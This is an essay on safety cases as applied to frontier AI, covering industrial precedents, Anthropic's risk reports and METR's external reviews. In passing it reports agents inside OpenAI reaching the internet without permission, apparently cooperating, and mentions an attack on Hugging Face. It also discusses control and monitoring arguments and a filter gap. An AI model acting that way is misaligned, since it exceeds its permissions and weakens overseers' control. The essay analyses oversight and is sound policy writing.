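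Safety cases have not always prevented failures. Between 2004 and 2007, British inspectors visited about 100 offshore installations and found widespread problems with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, although regulators had accepted a safety case for each one. In 2009 an oil well off Australia, which also requires safety cases, blew out and leaked for more than ten weeks. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, reported that she had looked for evidence on whether safety cases work and found mostly opinions and advice on how to write them. She worried that people arguing that a system is safe will focus on evidence that supports their argument, and recommended that they try to show it is unsafe instead.

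Safety cases probably help when operators take them seriously and a competent regulator can reject them, because a hazard that nobody has written down is hard to control. Without those conditions, they probably do little good and can do harm by making people feel safer than they are.

### Proposals for AI

Two papers in 2024 applied safety cases to frontier AI. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make. It could argue that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would stop it from causing one, or that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one even if it could. If AI systems become much better than people at judging these risks, the developer could also rely on the opinion of an AI adviser that it has shown to be credible. The paper recommended that regulators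 also consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is too dangerous.

Marie Buhl and colleagues explained in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* how companies and governments could use safety cases to decide whether to develop or release a model. The developer chooses how to show that its model is safe, so a requirement to provide a safety case doesn't become outdated as easily as a rule that fixes technical details. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write a fully convincing safety case for a very capable model.

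European regulators have adopted part of the idea. Under the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act, developers are asked to explain why a model's risks are acceptable before putting it on the market, and to describe foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. These conditions are equivalent to defeaters in a safety case. But the code is voluntary, and a developer can release a model without the AI Office accepting its explanation.

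The easiest argument for a model's safety is that the model is unable to cause serious harm, but this argument is becoming harder to make. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's mistakes in interpreting instructions and choosing what to measure, and partly on signs that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend. Because the second reason is a forecast, it would miss a sudden jump in abilities.

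### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk report is probably the nearest thing to a safety case that a frontier developer regularly publishes. In a 2025 pilot version, the company argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, which agreed with the conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the later model Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but could have analyzed some of it further.

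METR was much more critical of another argument, in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at judging such things about their own work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

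METR's own reasons included its tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. The absence of reports is evidence from experience, available only because Anthropic had already released the model. METR published its review in May, about three months after the release, so the review could not have affected the decision to release it. METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company already had by then.

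Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 report covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, explains that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap affected its assessment of help with known chemical and biological weapons. A safety argument that depended on those filters would have been wrong during that time but would have looked as convincing as before.

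Risk ratings such as "low" are also hard to check. British regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for almost any worker, so an operator can compare its estimate with that figure. When Anthropic moves a risk from "very low" to "low", outsiders can't tell whether it thinks the chance has doubled or risen a hundredfold.

Still, Anthropic volunteered much of this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admitted being wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because the company revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. That is an improvement on the Nimrod safety case, which concealed how much work was left unfinished.

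### How the August report understated the speed of research

In its public August report, Anthropic put the speedup of its research below a factor of two, the threshold in its policy, but it was less confident in the private version. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which read both versions, thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

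The difference between two and the 1.97 METR calculated hardly matters. But Anthropic left the most important defeater, its own doubt about which side of the threshold it was on, out of the version most people could read. METR staff then examined internal data and interviewed researchers from August 12 to October 29. Most of the staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

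This finding concerns speed, but METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. The threshold was meant as an early warning, so a company that says it hasn't been crossed when it may have been loses some of the time the warning was supposed to provide.

Readers have to take much of METR's finding on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, because evidence of how a company sped up its research also shows others how to do it. But it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from every public official, since a regulator could review it in confidence. Mowshowitz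 (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors have quickly gained much better access. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also test the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not ask for any redactions.

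Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto publication. The company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

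Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because bank supervisors have government power, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has only about 35 employees. It takes no cash from AI companies for its work but accepts free use of their models. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at those companies.

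METR's conduct is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to be useful. It called the evidence in one Anthropic report inadequate and publicly questioned whether the company had crossed a threshold. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. The Health and Safety Executive can keep a platform from operating, whereas METR can only publish its findings. QinetiQ's failure over the Nimrod shows that an independent adviser is of little use if it doesn't check the work, but even one that does can achieve little if nobody has to act on its advice.

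Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They put the best current practice, as of January 2026, at the lowest level, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out material deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. The paper also calls for a body to oversee the auditors and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. These rules would answer part of Gyges's criticism, but they would be hard to follow in a small field where most experts know each other.

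### Hazards nobody thought of

The main objection to safety cases is that they can cover only the hazards people have thought of. An operator may control every hazard on its list and still suffer a disaster caused by one that nobody listed. A long, well-organized document could make this more likely by persuading people that the list is complete.

An argument from inability partly avoids the problem. If a model is too weak to do anything dangerous, its developer doesn't need to list all the ways it might do harm. Once the model is capable of harm, the developer has to argue that its controls would work, which means accounting for every way around them. The objection therefore becomes more serious as models improve.

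Outsiders can find hazards that the developer missed. In its May review, METR noticed that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research and had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before then. Six months later, this acceleration was the main subject of METR's assessment. In February and March 2026, with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had also studied the risk that agents used inside AI companies would start running without permission, as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. OpenAI's agents began reaching the internet without permission that May.

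But outsiders have blind spots too, especially if they have the same training and friends as the people they assess. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A regulator could get more varied criticism by paying a rival team to write the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed, and rewarding the team for each serious hazard the developer had left out.

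Stating defeaters in advance helps with surprises because people can recognize that an assumption has failed without understanding why. Suppose OpenAI had needed a safety case for its hacking tests, and had written that the tests were safe only as long as no agent could reach the internet. When the team saw agents online in late May, the argument would have failed, and the tests would have had to stop until someone made a better one. The team would not have needed to work out that the agents were cooperating or imagine an attack on Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

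They also want serious incidents to trigger a new review, and the Nimrod shows why the review should be compulsory. In November 2004, a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod in flight, and the crew landed safely. The fault was in the same system that later helped to start the fatal fire. The people responsible for the safety case had several months to reconsider their conclusions after the burst, but they completed the document without doing so.
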